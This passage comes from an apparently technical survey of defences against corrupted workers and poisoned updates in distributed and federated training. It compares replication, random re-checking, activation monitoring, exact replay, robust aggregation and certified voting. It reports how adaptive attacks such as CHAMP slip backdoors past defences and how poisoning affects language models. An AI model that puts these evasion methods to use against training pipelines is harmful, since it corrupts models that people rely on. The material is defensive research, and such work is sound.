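Colluding attackers can avoid this by choosing whom to contradict. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 of seven are corrupted. They send false results only on portions that they share with workers 4, 5 and 6, and they always agree with worker 7. The server finds two fully linked sets of equal size, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and cannot determine which is honest. It falls back on a majority vote for each portion, followed by a robust rule. But the attackers must leave most portions alone to stay hidden. Konstantinidis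 and colleagues prove that they can capture at most half as many portions as there are ways to choose r workers from 2b. For two attackers and r = 3, that is two portions out of 455.

The table shows the largest share of results that attackers can control in a cluster of 15 workers with three copies of each portion.

| Corrupted workers | No replication | DETOX | ByzShield | Aspis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
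| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% | 13% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% | 40% |

Under ALIE, with two or four of the 15 workers corrupted in the most damaging way, Aspis was at least 35 percentage points more accurate on average than the median alone or DETOX. It did less well against reversed gradients, even though attackers controlled far fewer results. Konstantinidis and colleagues blame the batch size. With 455 portions, a batch must contain at least 455 examples. In the ALIE tests with 15 workers, Aspis used batches of 14,560 examples, while the other schemes used 480. Very large batches can slow learning and make the final model less accurate. Aspis also took up to five times as long to train.

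A lighter version, Aspis+, needs only 35 portions for 15 workers. It changes the assignment every round and keeps a record of disagreements, so an attacker contradicts more honest workers as training goes on. A worker that has contradicted more than b others must be corrupted, because at least one of those others is honest. In the image experiments, Aspis+ found every attacker within about five rounds, and under the ALIE attack its models were at least 15 percentage points more accurate than those of the other methods. But the attackers in these tests were chosen at random and stayed the same for 50 rounds. Aspis+ therefore suits faulty machines better than an adversary that keeps changing which workers it corrupts.

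### Checking a random part of the work

All these schemes repeat the whole computation. A server can instead re-run a random part of it and expel any worker that it catches. If a worker falsifies a share a of its results and the server checks N of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false result is

1 − (1 − a)^N.

If a worker cheats on 10% of its results, checking 22 of them at random gives a 90% chance of detection, and checking 44 gives 99%. If it cheats on 1%, the same chances require 230 and 459 checks. The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of results, so for a worker that has sent 100,000 results, 459 checks add less than half a percent to the work. These detection rates hold only if the worker must commit to a result before it learns whether the server will check it.

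Random checks often miss rare cheating. If a worker sends one false result in 10,000 and the server re-runs 1% of the results, it has a 1% chance of finding the false one. Under plain averaging, one false update can ruin the model. Even a worker that always cheats gets 19 false updates through on average before the server catches it, if the server checks each result with a probability of 5%. A server that uses random checks therefore also needs to limit the effect of each update or keep earlier versions of the model to restore.

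Nirupam Gupta and Nitin Vaidya combined random checks with replication in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (2019). In most rounds, one worker computes each gradient. In randomly chosen rounds, b + 1 workers compute each gradient. Since at most b workers are corrupted, at least one of these is honest, so a false result always causes a disagreement. If the results disagree, the server asks b more workers to compute the same gradient. The majority of the 2b + 1 results must be correct, so the server can identify the workers that sent false ones and remove them from training. If the same workers stay corrupted throughout, the server has to do this at most b times.

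With b = 2 and checks in 10% of rounds, the server needs about 1.2 computations per gradient, compared with DRACO's five. However, false gradients may enter the model in unchecked rounds. A worker that keeps cheating will almost certainly be caught eventually, and training can then recover. But an attacker that behaves well until the last few rounds may escape detection, and the model has no time to recover.

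Random checks can also work without a central server. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2022), Eduard Gorbunov, Alexander Borzunov and colleagues designed such a system for volunteers who pool their computers to train on public data. Each participant, or *peer*, publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its gradient, so it cannot change the gradient later. The peers then generate a random number together and use it to pick the validators and the peers whose work they will repeat. If a validator reports a mismatch, the other peers redo the computation and ban the validator or the accused peer, whichever was wrong. Centred clipping limits the damage an attacker can do before a validator catches it.

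Corrupted validators can hide one another's cheating. Suppose seven of 16 peers are corrupted, and one randomly chosen peer checks another in each round. A given attacker is checked in one round out of 16 on average, and its validator is honest 60% of the time. If the attacker cheats in every round, the chance of catching it is 3.75% per round, about 50% after 18 rounds and 98% after 100. Attackers must not be able to influence the draw, as with random selection of clients for a round.

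### When each machine holds only part of the model

The schemes above assume that each worker can compute a gradient for the whole model, but a large language model may not fit on one volunteer's machine. In *pipeline parallelism*, each worker holds only a few layers, known as a stage. It passes its intermediate results, or *activations*, to the next stage, and gradients travel back through the stages. False activations from an early stage distort the results of later stages, so honest workers there can appear to be at fault.

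One defence is to have two workers do every task and compare their results. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) accept in *SENTINEL* that full duplication guarantees detection, but object that it uses half of the available computing power. They also reject occasional random checks because some attacks wreck the model within a few rounds.

SENTINEL does not repeat any training work. Trusted machines between the stages keep a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through, and use four measures of how far each new message departs from that average. The alarm threshold adapts as training changes. An extreme deviation gets a worker banned immediately. A milder one counts as a violation, and a worker with five violations is banned. Workers can clear a violation by behaving normally for 100 rounds.

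In the main experiments, 128 workers trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model was split into 16 stages with eight workers each, and two workers were corrupted in each stage open to attack. Without an attack, the model's validation loss was 3.82 (lower is better). When attackers replaced activations with zeros, the loss was 11.76 without SENTINEL and 3.81 with it. SENTINEL identified every attacker in most of the tests that falsified activations.

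SENTINEL caught none of the corrupted workers that reversed their gradients or randomly flipped the signs of some entries, and the loss ended between 3.89 and 3.99. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that attacks which escape detection do much less damage than those it catches. The damage is still noticeable, because at a loss of 3.99 the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability, on a geometric average, than at 3.82. Duplication would have exposed these attackers, because a gradient with flipped signs does not match a correct copy.

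Dolatabadi and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter model with 176 workers under a mixture of activation attacks. SENTINEL found 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

The method also assumes an honest majority in every stage. The main experiments ensured this by placing exactly two corrupted workers among the eight in each attacked stage. If the server had assigned workers at random, with a quarter of them corrupted, each stage would have had about an 11% chance of containing four or more attackers. The paper assumes that the first and last stages are honest. Across the 14 stages between them, the chance of at least one containing four or more attackers is about 80%. Small stages have the same problem as small round samples. The paper's own formula for a safe number of attackers gives no protection with only eight workers per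 stage, but with 100 per stage and 16 stages, it allows about 31% of workers to be corrupted at a 1% risk.

### Exact replay and rounding errors

Comparing repeated work depends on honest computers getting the same answer. They often do not, because computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between chip models and even between runs on the same chip.

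Konstantinidis and colleagues found that honest gradients matched exactly on ordinary processors but differed slightly on graphics processors, by less than one part in a million. They therefore treated two gradients as equal if they differed by at most 1/100,000 of the longer one's length. False gradients, even those from ALIE, differed by at least 100,000 times as much. An attacker could hide changes below this tolerance, but 10,000 such changes in the same direction would add up to only a tenth of one gradient. Less precise number formats need a wider tolerance, which lets attackers hide larger changes.

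A tolerance works for single steps that start from the same parameters. Over a long run, small differences carry into later steps and can grow, so two honest runs may end with visibly different models. To check a whole run, an auditor needs *bit-exact replay*, in which a second computer reproduces every digit. For this, the programmers must fix the random seeds, the order of the data and the order of every addition.

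*Verde* (2025), by Arasu Arun and colleagues, lets a customer check a training job by giving it to several providers. A library fixes the order of operations so that honest providers get identical results on different hardware. If the results differ, a referee finds the first step at which they diverged, then the first operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. The customer gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. By repeatedly halving the run, the referee can find the first disputed step among 10,000 in 14 comparisons.

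With exact replay, an auditor can also check part of a run that only one provider carried out. The provider saves the model at regular intervals and publishes a fingerprint of each saved version. The auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved version at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the fingerprint published for the end. This method suits *fine-tuning*, the short additional training that adapts a finished model to a new task. If a run has 50 intervals and the provider cheated in one, replaying ten gives a 20% chance of finding it. To be certain, the auditor would have to replay all 50, which may be affordable for fine-tuning but would double the cost of training a large model from scratch.

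Replaying a computation later can show that its result was wrong, but it does not protect training in the meantime. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider checks on saved versions ineffective against attacks that aim to disrupt training while it is running.

### Faults that repetition cannot find

Repeated computation does not carry over to federated learning, where the server cannot hand out the clients' data. Rajput et al. and Konstantinidis et al. both acknowledge this limitation of their own schemes. For four others to recompute a client's update, the client would have to give them its private records. Even one random check by the server would require a client to reveal its records.

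Checks on the computation also fail to detect poisoned data. Suppose an attacker adds mislabelled pictures to a datacentre's training set. Under DRACO, all five workers in a group compute the gradient on those pictures correctly and send identical vectors, so the vote is unanimous and the model learns the wrong labels. Training several models on separate parts of the data and taking a vote on their predictions can limit such damage.

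The same applies to a bug in software that all the workers share. N-version programming deals with shared bugs by using programs written by different teams, but exact comparison requires the workers to perform the same operations in the same order. If an operator gives the workers different numerical libraries, an error in one library may show up as a disagreement, but honest workers' results will also differ in their last digits. The operator then has to widen the tolerance, and a false gradient within it will pass as a rounding error.

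## How these schemes compare with robust aggregation

A server that repeats computations can recover the exact gradient, and a group vote can prove that an attack would not change certain labels. Robust aggregation does neither, but it works with data the server cannot access, and it produces a single model. Because the guarantees differ, a single accuracy figure cannot rank the defences.

### What each defence guarantees

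Robust aggregation limits how far the merged update can stray from the honest average, which limits the error that remains after long training. For example, the rule from Cambus and colleagues keeps the merged update less than (1 + √2)·r, or about 2.4r, from the honest average, whatever a corrupted minority sends, where r is the radius of the smallest ball that encloses the honest updates. But this limit applies to the model's parameters, not its answers, so it does not rule out a backdoor.

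| Defence | Guarantee | Limit on corruption | Who must hold the data | Training cost | Communication cost | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation | Bounded training error | Under half of the updates in a round, less for some rules | Clients | More work for the server when it merges updates | No extra | One model |
| Group vote, separate groups | Unchanged label on certified inputs | Each input's certified number, at most half the number of groups | Clients | One small training run per group | About the same per client | One model per group |
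| Replication, as in DRACO | Exact gradient | b workers, if 2b + 1 compute each gradient | Server | 2b + 1 times the computation | More data to hand out, one vector back per worker | One model |
| Random re-checking | Known probability of catching false results | Any number of workers, if the checker is honest | Server | The share of work that the server repeats | Workers must commit to results | One model |
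| Random selection | None of its own | Depends on the aggregation rule | Clients | Fewer clients work in each round | Fewer updates per round | One model |

A robust rule's limit on corrupted clients applies to each round separately, while a group vote's limit covers every client corrupted at any point in training. A phone that an attacker controls for one day therefore counts in full against the vote's limit, but it affects robust aggregation only in the rounds it joins.

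### A benchmark of robust rules

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. They trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with even and uneven data across clients, and with one or several local training steps per round, which makes 2,040 combinations. Eight attacks were untargeted, and the other seven were designed to make the classifier predict a chosen wrong label, six of them through a backdoor.

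The table gives averages for some of the defences. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and drops the updates furthest along it.

| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Success of targeted attacks, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
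| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Norm-bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10. FLTrust was the best defence in this table against untargeted attacks on both datasets, but nearly half of the targeted attempts on CIFAR-10 succeeded against it. Multi-Krum stopped most of those attempts but did worse than plain averaging under untargeted attacks on MNIST.

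Every defence did worse against untargeted attacks when clients' data were uneven. FLTrust still averaged about 80%, while the next best, DnC and norm-bounding, reached about 66%. FLTrust's advantage comes from the server's clean dataset. *XFED* objects that such a dataset breaks a basic principle of federated learning, under which the server stores no client data. The operator could collect the examples separately, and 100 were enough for digits in the FLCert tests. Finding examples that represent private messages or hospital records would be harder.

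Zhang and colleagues also raised the share of corrupted clients from 10% to 48% in tests with 50 clients on MNIST. Average accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 1% with FLTrust and DnC, 20% with FLAME and 35% with Krum. Most of the simpler statistical rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, which is still practical because averaging is quick. But DnC took 735 times as long, and DeepSight took 1.7 million times as long.

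The benchmark provides little evidence about the alternatives to robust aggregation. All clients took part in every round, so it did not test random selection, and it included neither group votes nor replication. The closest method it tested was bucketing, which groups the updates at random. Bucketing's poor results may be partly due to the test settings. With two updates per bucket, four corrupted clients out of 20 can spoil four of the ten buckets, one more than Krum can tolerate. A group vote does not have this particular problem, because it never merges its groups' models.

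### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A benchmark can test only the attacks it includes. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) tested a backdoor attack called CHAMP, which adjusts itself during training so that its updates keep resembling honest ones. In the test, one of ten clients was corrupted, all ten took part in every round, and their data were similar.

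Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan kept the success rate of an ordinary backdoor attack at or below 3.1%. The CHAMP attack succeeded against all three at least 96% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and at least 82% on CIFAR-10. The median and the trimmed mean let through 18% to 28% of ordinary attempts and 20% to 37% of CHAMP's. Accuracy on clean inputs mostly fell by less than three percentage points, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have had little warning.

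The three rules that failed badly also did best against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Their good scores in that benchmark depended on attackers sending updates that stood out.

*XFED* reports similar reversals for an untargeted attack in which the corrupted clients neither communicate with each other nor know which defence the server uses. With 20% of clients corrupted, the stronger version of the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 22 percentage points under Multi-Krum, 26 under the median, 51 under the trimmed mean and 68 under FLAME. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 79 points under FLAME, although it had been one of the better defences in the benchmark. Under FLTrust, accuracy fell by less than nine points on every dataset.

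Random selection might weaken CHAMP, because a client that rarely takes part gets little feedback on whether its updates work, but McGaughey and colleagues did not test this. *XFED* did test sampling, with the server drawing 500 of 50,000 clients per round, and its attack still did more damage than earlier ones against nearly every defence except FLTrust. This is unsurprising, because attackers make up about a fifth of every round when samples are this large. Sampling would help more if attackers made up 0.1% of clients or less, the share that Shejwalkar and others considered realistic in their production-scale study.

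### Guessing the number of corrupted clients

Most robust rules also need a setting, c, for the number of corrupted updates they should withstand. The true number, b, is usually unknown. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) works out what happens when c and b differ.

If c is less than b, there is no general guarantee, and they construct cases in which the model's error grows without limit. If c is at least b, the rule works, but a needlessly high setting makes it less accurate. For n clients, the robustness constant κ, which measures the merged update's squared error relative to the variance of the honest updates, cannot be lower than

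c / (n − b − c).

Krum combined with nearest neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this bound. With 16 clients, four of them corrupted, the bound is 0.5 if the server sets c to 4 and 1.4 if it sets c to 7. Even if no clients are corrupted, setting c to 4 gives a bound of 0.33.

A cautious aggregation rule can make the model less accurate. Suppose that c honest clients hold unusual data that favour a different model from everyone else's. A rule designed to withstand c corrupted clients may ignore these honest ones, since their updates could equally well be an attack. The model then never learns from their data, however long training lasts. The proof uses such a case to show that the remaining error can be as large as c·G²/(n − b − c), where G² measures how much honest clients differ.

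Chen and colleagues tested this by training a network on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using the trimmed mean for aggregation. The corrupted clients sent random noise. The table gives accuracy for two of the three data splits they used. Guessing would give 10%.

| Number the rule withstands (c) | None corrupted, very uneven data | None corrupted, fairly even data | Four corrupted, very uneven data | Four corrupted, fairly even data |
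|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Underestimating the number of corrupted clients by one lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points. Overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by 11 points when the data were very uneven and by about two when they were fairly even. An operator should therefore guess high, but with very uneven data and no attacker, protecting against seven corrupted clients still lowered accuracy by 22 points.

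With very uneven data, the trimmed mean with a setting of 4 was more accurate when four clients were corrupted than when none were. This is probably because it always removes the same number of values, so when no client sends noise, it removes only values from honest clients.

Operators who select clients at random have to assume a high number of corrupted clients per sample, in case they draw an unlucky one. On FEMNIST, Allouah and others needed to assume 11 out of 26. At that setting, Chen and colleagues' bound for a sample with three corrupted clients is 0.92, compared with 0.15 if the server had known the exact number. Smaller samples reduce communication but make the robust rule less accurate.

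A group vote does not require an estimate of b during training. The operator checks afterwards whether each input's certified number is high enough. But the operator must choose the number of groups in advance, and more groups mean weaker models even without an attack. Replication requires the estimate before training, because b determines how many workers compute each gradient. Overestimating b wastes computation but leaves the gradient exact.

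### Why certified and measured accuracy are not interchangeable

Certified accuracy and accuracy under a known attack are both percentages, and papers often plot both against the number of corrupted clients. But they are bounds on opposite sides of the number that an operator wants to know, which is the accuracy under the worst possible attack by m corrupted clients:

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the worst attack ≤ accuracy under any attack tested.

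FLCert certified 74% accuracy on unevenly divided MNIST with 100 of 1,000 clients corrupted. If a robust rule scores 85% under the three strongest attacks anyone has tried, its worst case is at most 85% and could be close to zero, while FLCert's is at least 74%. These figures don't show which system would do better against a capable attacker, or even against those three attacks, since FLCert might score 90% under them.

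Measured accuracy can fall when someone invents a better attack. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate against the same Krum defence rose from 3.1% to 100% when McGaughey and colleagues replaced the ordinary attack with CHAMP.

Certified accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it can be far too pessimistic. For example, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* divided a set of human preference data among 20 copies of a language model and had the copies vote on each token. Even if all 20 agree, the vote can't certify a token against more than nine altered examples. Against nine, the basic method certified the first token of the reply for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model.

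The same paper then tested an attack that altered 10% of the dataset, thousands of examples, to make the model mention a chosen subject, such as a car company. The certificate guarantees nothing at that level, but the vote reduced the attack's success in all 24 tests. In the test where a single model did worst, the success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. The vote may have worked because the attack could succeed only if a majority of the models inserted the same words at the same point. This is a good result, but it doesn't guarantee that the vote would work against other attacks.

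A certificate also gives no protection against attacks that exceed its limit. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues included CRFL, which certifies predictions by clipping a single model's parameters and adding random noise to them. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 63.4% of the time against CRFL, compared with 57.9% against plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues did not report how many of CRFL's predictions had a certificate that covered these attacks.

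Better analysis can narrow the gap between the two kinds of figure. The usual certificate for a vote assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many labels must be changed to alter each model's answer, and uses these numbers to give the vote a much stronger certificate. If the models are robust, a vote among a few of them can give better guarantees than a vote among many, and using fewer models leaves each with more data to learn from. The method covers only changed labels and very wide networks, so it does not yet apply to a client that can send any update.

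### One model or many

The best argument for robust aggregation is practical. It trains one model on everyone's data and runs only that model for each prediction. It also suits large populations, because the number of corrupted clients it can tolerate grows with the population, while the number that a vote among separate groups can tolerate does not. The production-scale study suggests that even norm-bounding is enough if the attack is untargeted and only a tiny share of clients is corrupted.

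The best argument for votes and replication is that their proofs cover everything corrupted participants could send, including attacks not yet invented. In the CHAMP experiment, one of the ten clients was corrupted. If the server had divided the clients into five pairs and trained a model with each pair, the attacker could have controlled only one of the five votes. It could not have changed any label on which at least four models agreed, however well its updates imitated honest ones. The same would be true of a picture with a backdoor trigger, provided that clean models could still classify it.

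The drawback is that each model would learn from only a fifth of the data. McGaughey and colleagues did not test a vote, so nobody knows how accurate these five models would have been, or how often four would have agreed. The scheme might be worthwhile for ten hospitals that all hold enough records. Phones with 50 examples each would need to form large groups, and a single corrupted phone could spoil its whole group's model.

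Operators can combine these schemes with robust aggregation. DETOX votes on gradients before applying a robust rule, and FLCert can use robust aggregation inside each group. In *Robust Federated Inference*, Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) apply robust aggregation to the predictions of several trained models, some of which may be corrupted. They also train a small network to combine the predictions, exposing it to attacks during training so that it learns to resist them. Combined with robust aggregation, this network was 4.7 to 22.2 percentage points more accurate than existing robust methods.

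Predictions are easier to protect than updates in one respect, because they contain far fewer numbers. Cambus and colleagues describe a strict limit for keeping a combined vector inside the region that the honest vectors span: fewer than n/(d + 1) of the n vectors can be corrupted, where d is the length of each vector. This is hopeless for updates because d is so large. But a prediction over ten classes has only ten numbers, so a server that combines predictions from 100 models could meet the limit with nine corrupted models. The honest models could still be wrong, but the attackers could not push the combined prediction outside the range of the honest ones.

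### Comparisons that are still missing

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), points out that defences are hard to compare because researchers use different datasets, ways of dividing the data, attacks and measures of success. Comparing defences from different families is harder still. The FLCert paper compared group votes directly with robust aggregation rules, and the DETOX and ByzShield papers did the same for replication, but in each case the researchers were testing their own method.

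None of those tests used an attack like CHAMP, which came later, and neither CHAMP nor XFED was tested against a group vote or replication. The certificates would hold within their limits, but an operator would also want to know how quickly accuracy falls beyond those limits.

A fair test would give every defence the same clients, including the same corrupted ones, and the same total client work. It would include an attacker who knows the defence and report the final model's accuracy with and without an attack. Certified accuracy would need a separate column, next to the vote's measured accuracy under the same attacks. Testing replication would also require data that the server can hand out, so no single experiment could cover both phones and datacentres.

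No published work appears to compare group votes with robust aggregation for language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* compares votes with undefended models, using data held in one place, but it does show how much computation a large vote takes. The experiment divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use among 500 copies of a model with one billion parameters. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. For a typical request, an attacker would have needed to alter at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool. Running the copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

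Running all the copies in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but need far more hardware. Training only the last three layers let the copies share most of their computation and made the vote about six times faster. However, accuracy dropped to 54%, and the typical number of altered examples the vote could withstand fell from 249 to 163.

Robust aggregation would avoid running many models, but results from image classifiers may not carry over to language models. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the participants leave a pretrained model unchanged and train small additions to it. The additions use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which represents the change to a large table of parameters as the product of two much smaller tables, B and A.

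This makes outliers harder to spot. If B and A are single numbers, one client might send B = 2 and A = 3 while another sends B = −2 and A = −3. Both propose the same change, 6, but a rule that compares B and A separately would treat the clients as opposites. If it averaged them, it would get zero for both numbers and make no change. The server could multiply B by A before comparing clients, but for a large model that means working with the full-sized tables that LoRA was meant to avoid. A group vote avoids this problem because it compares the models' outputs.
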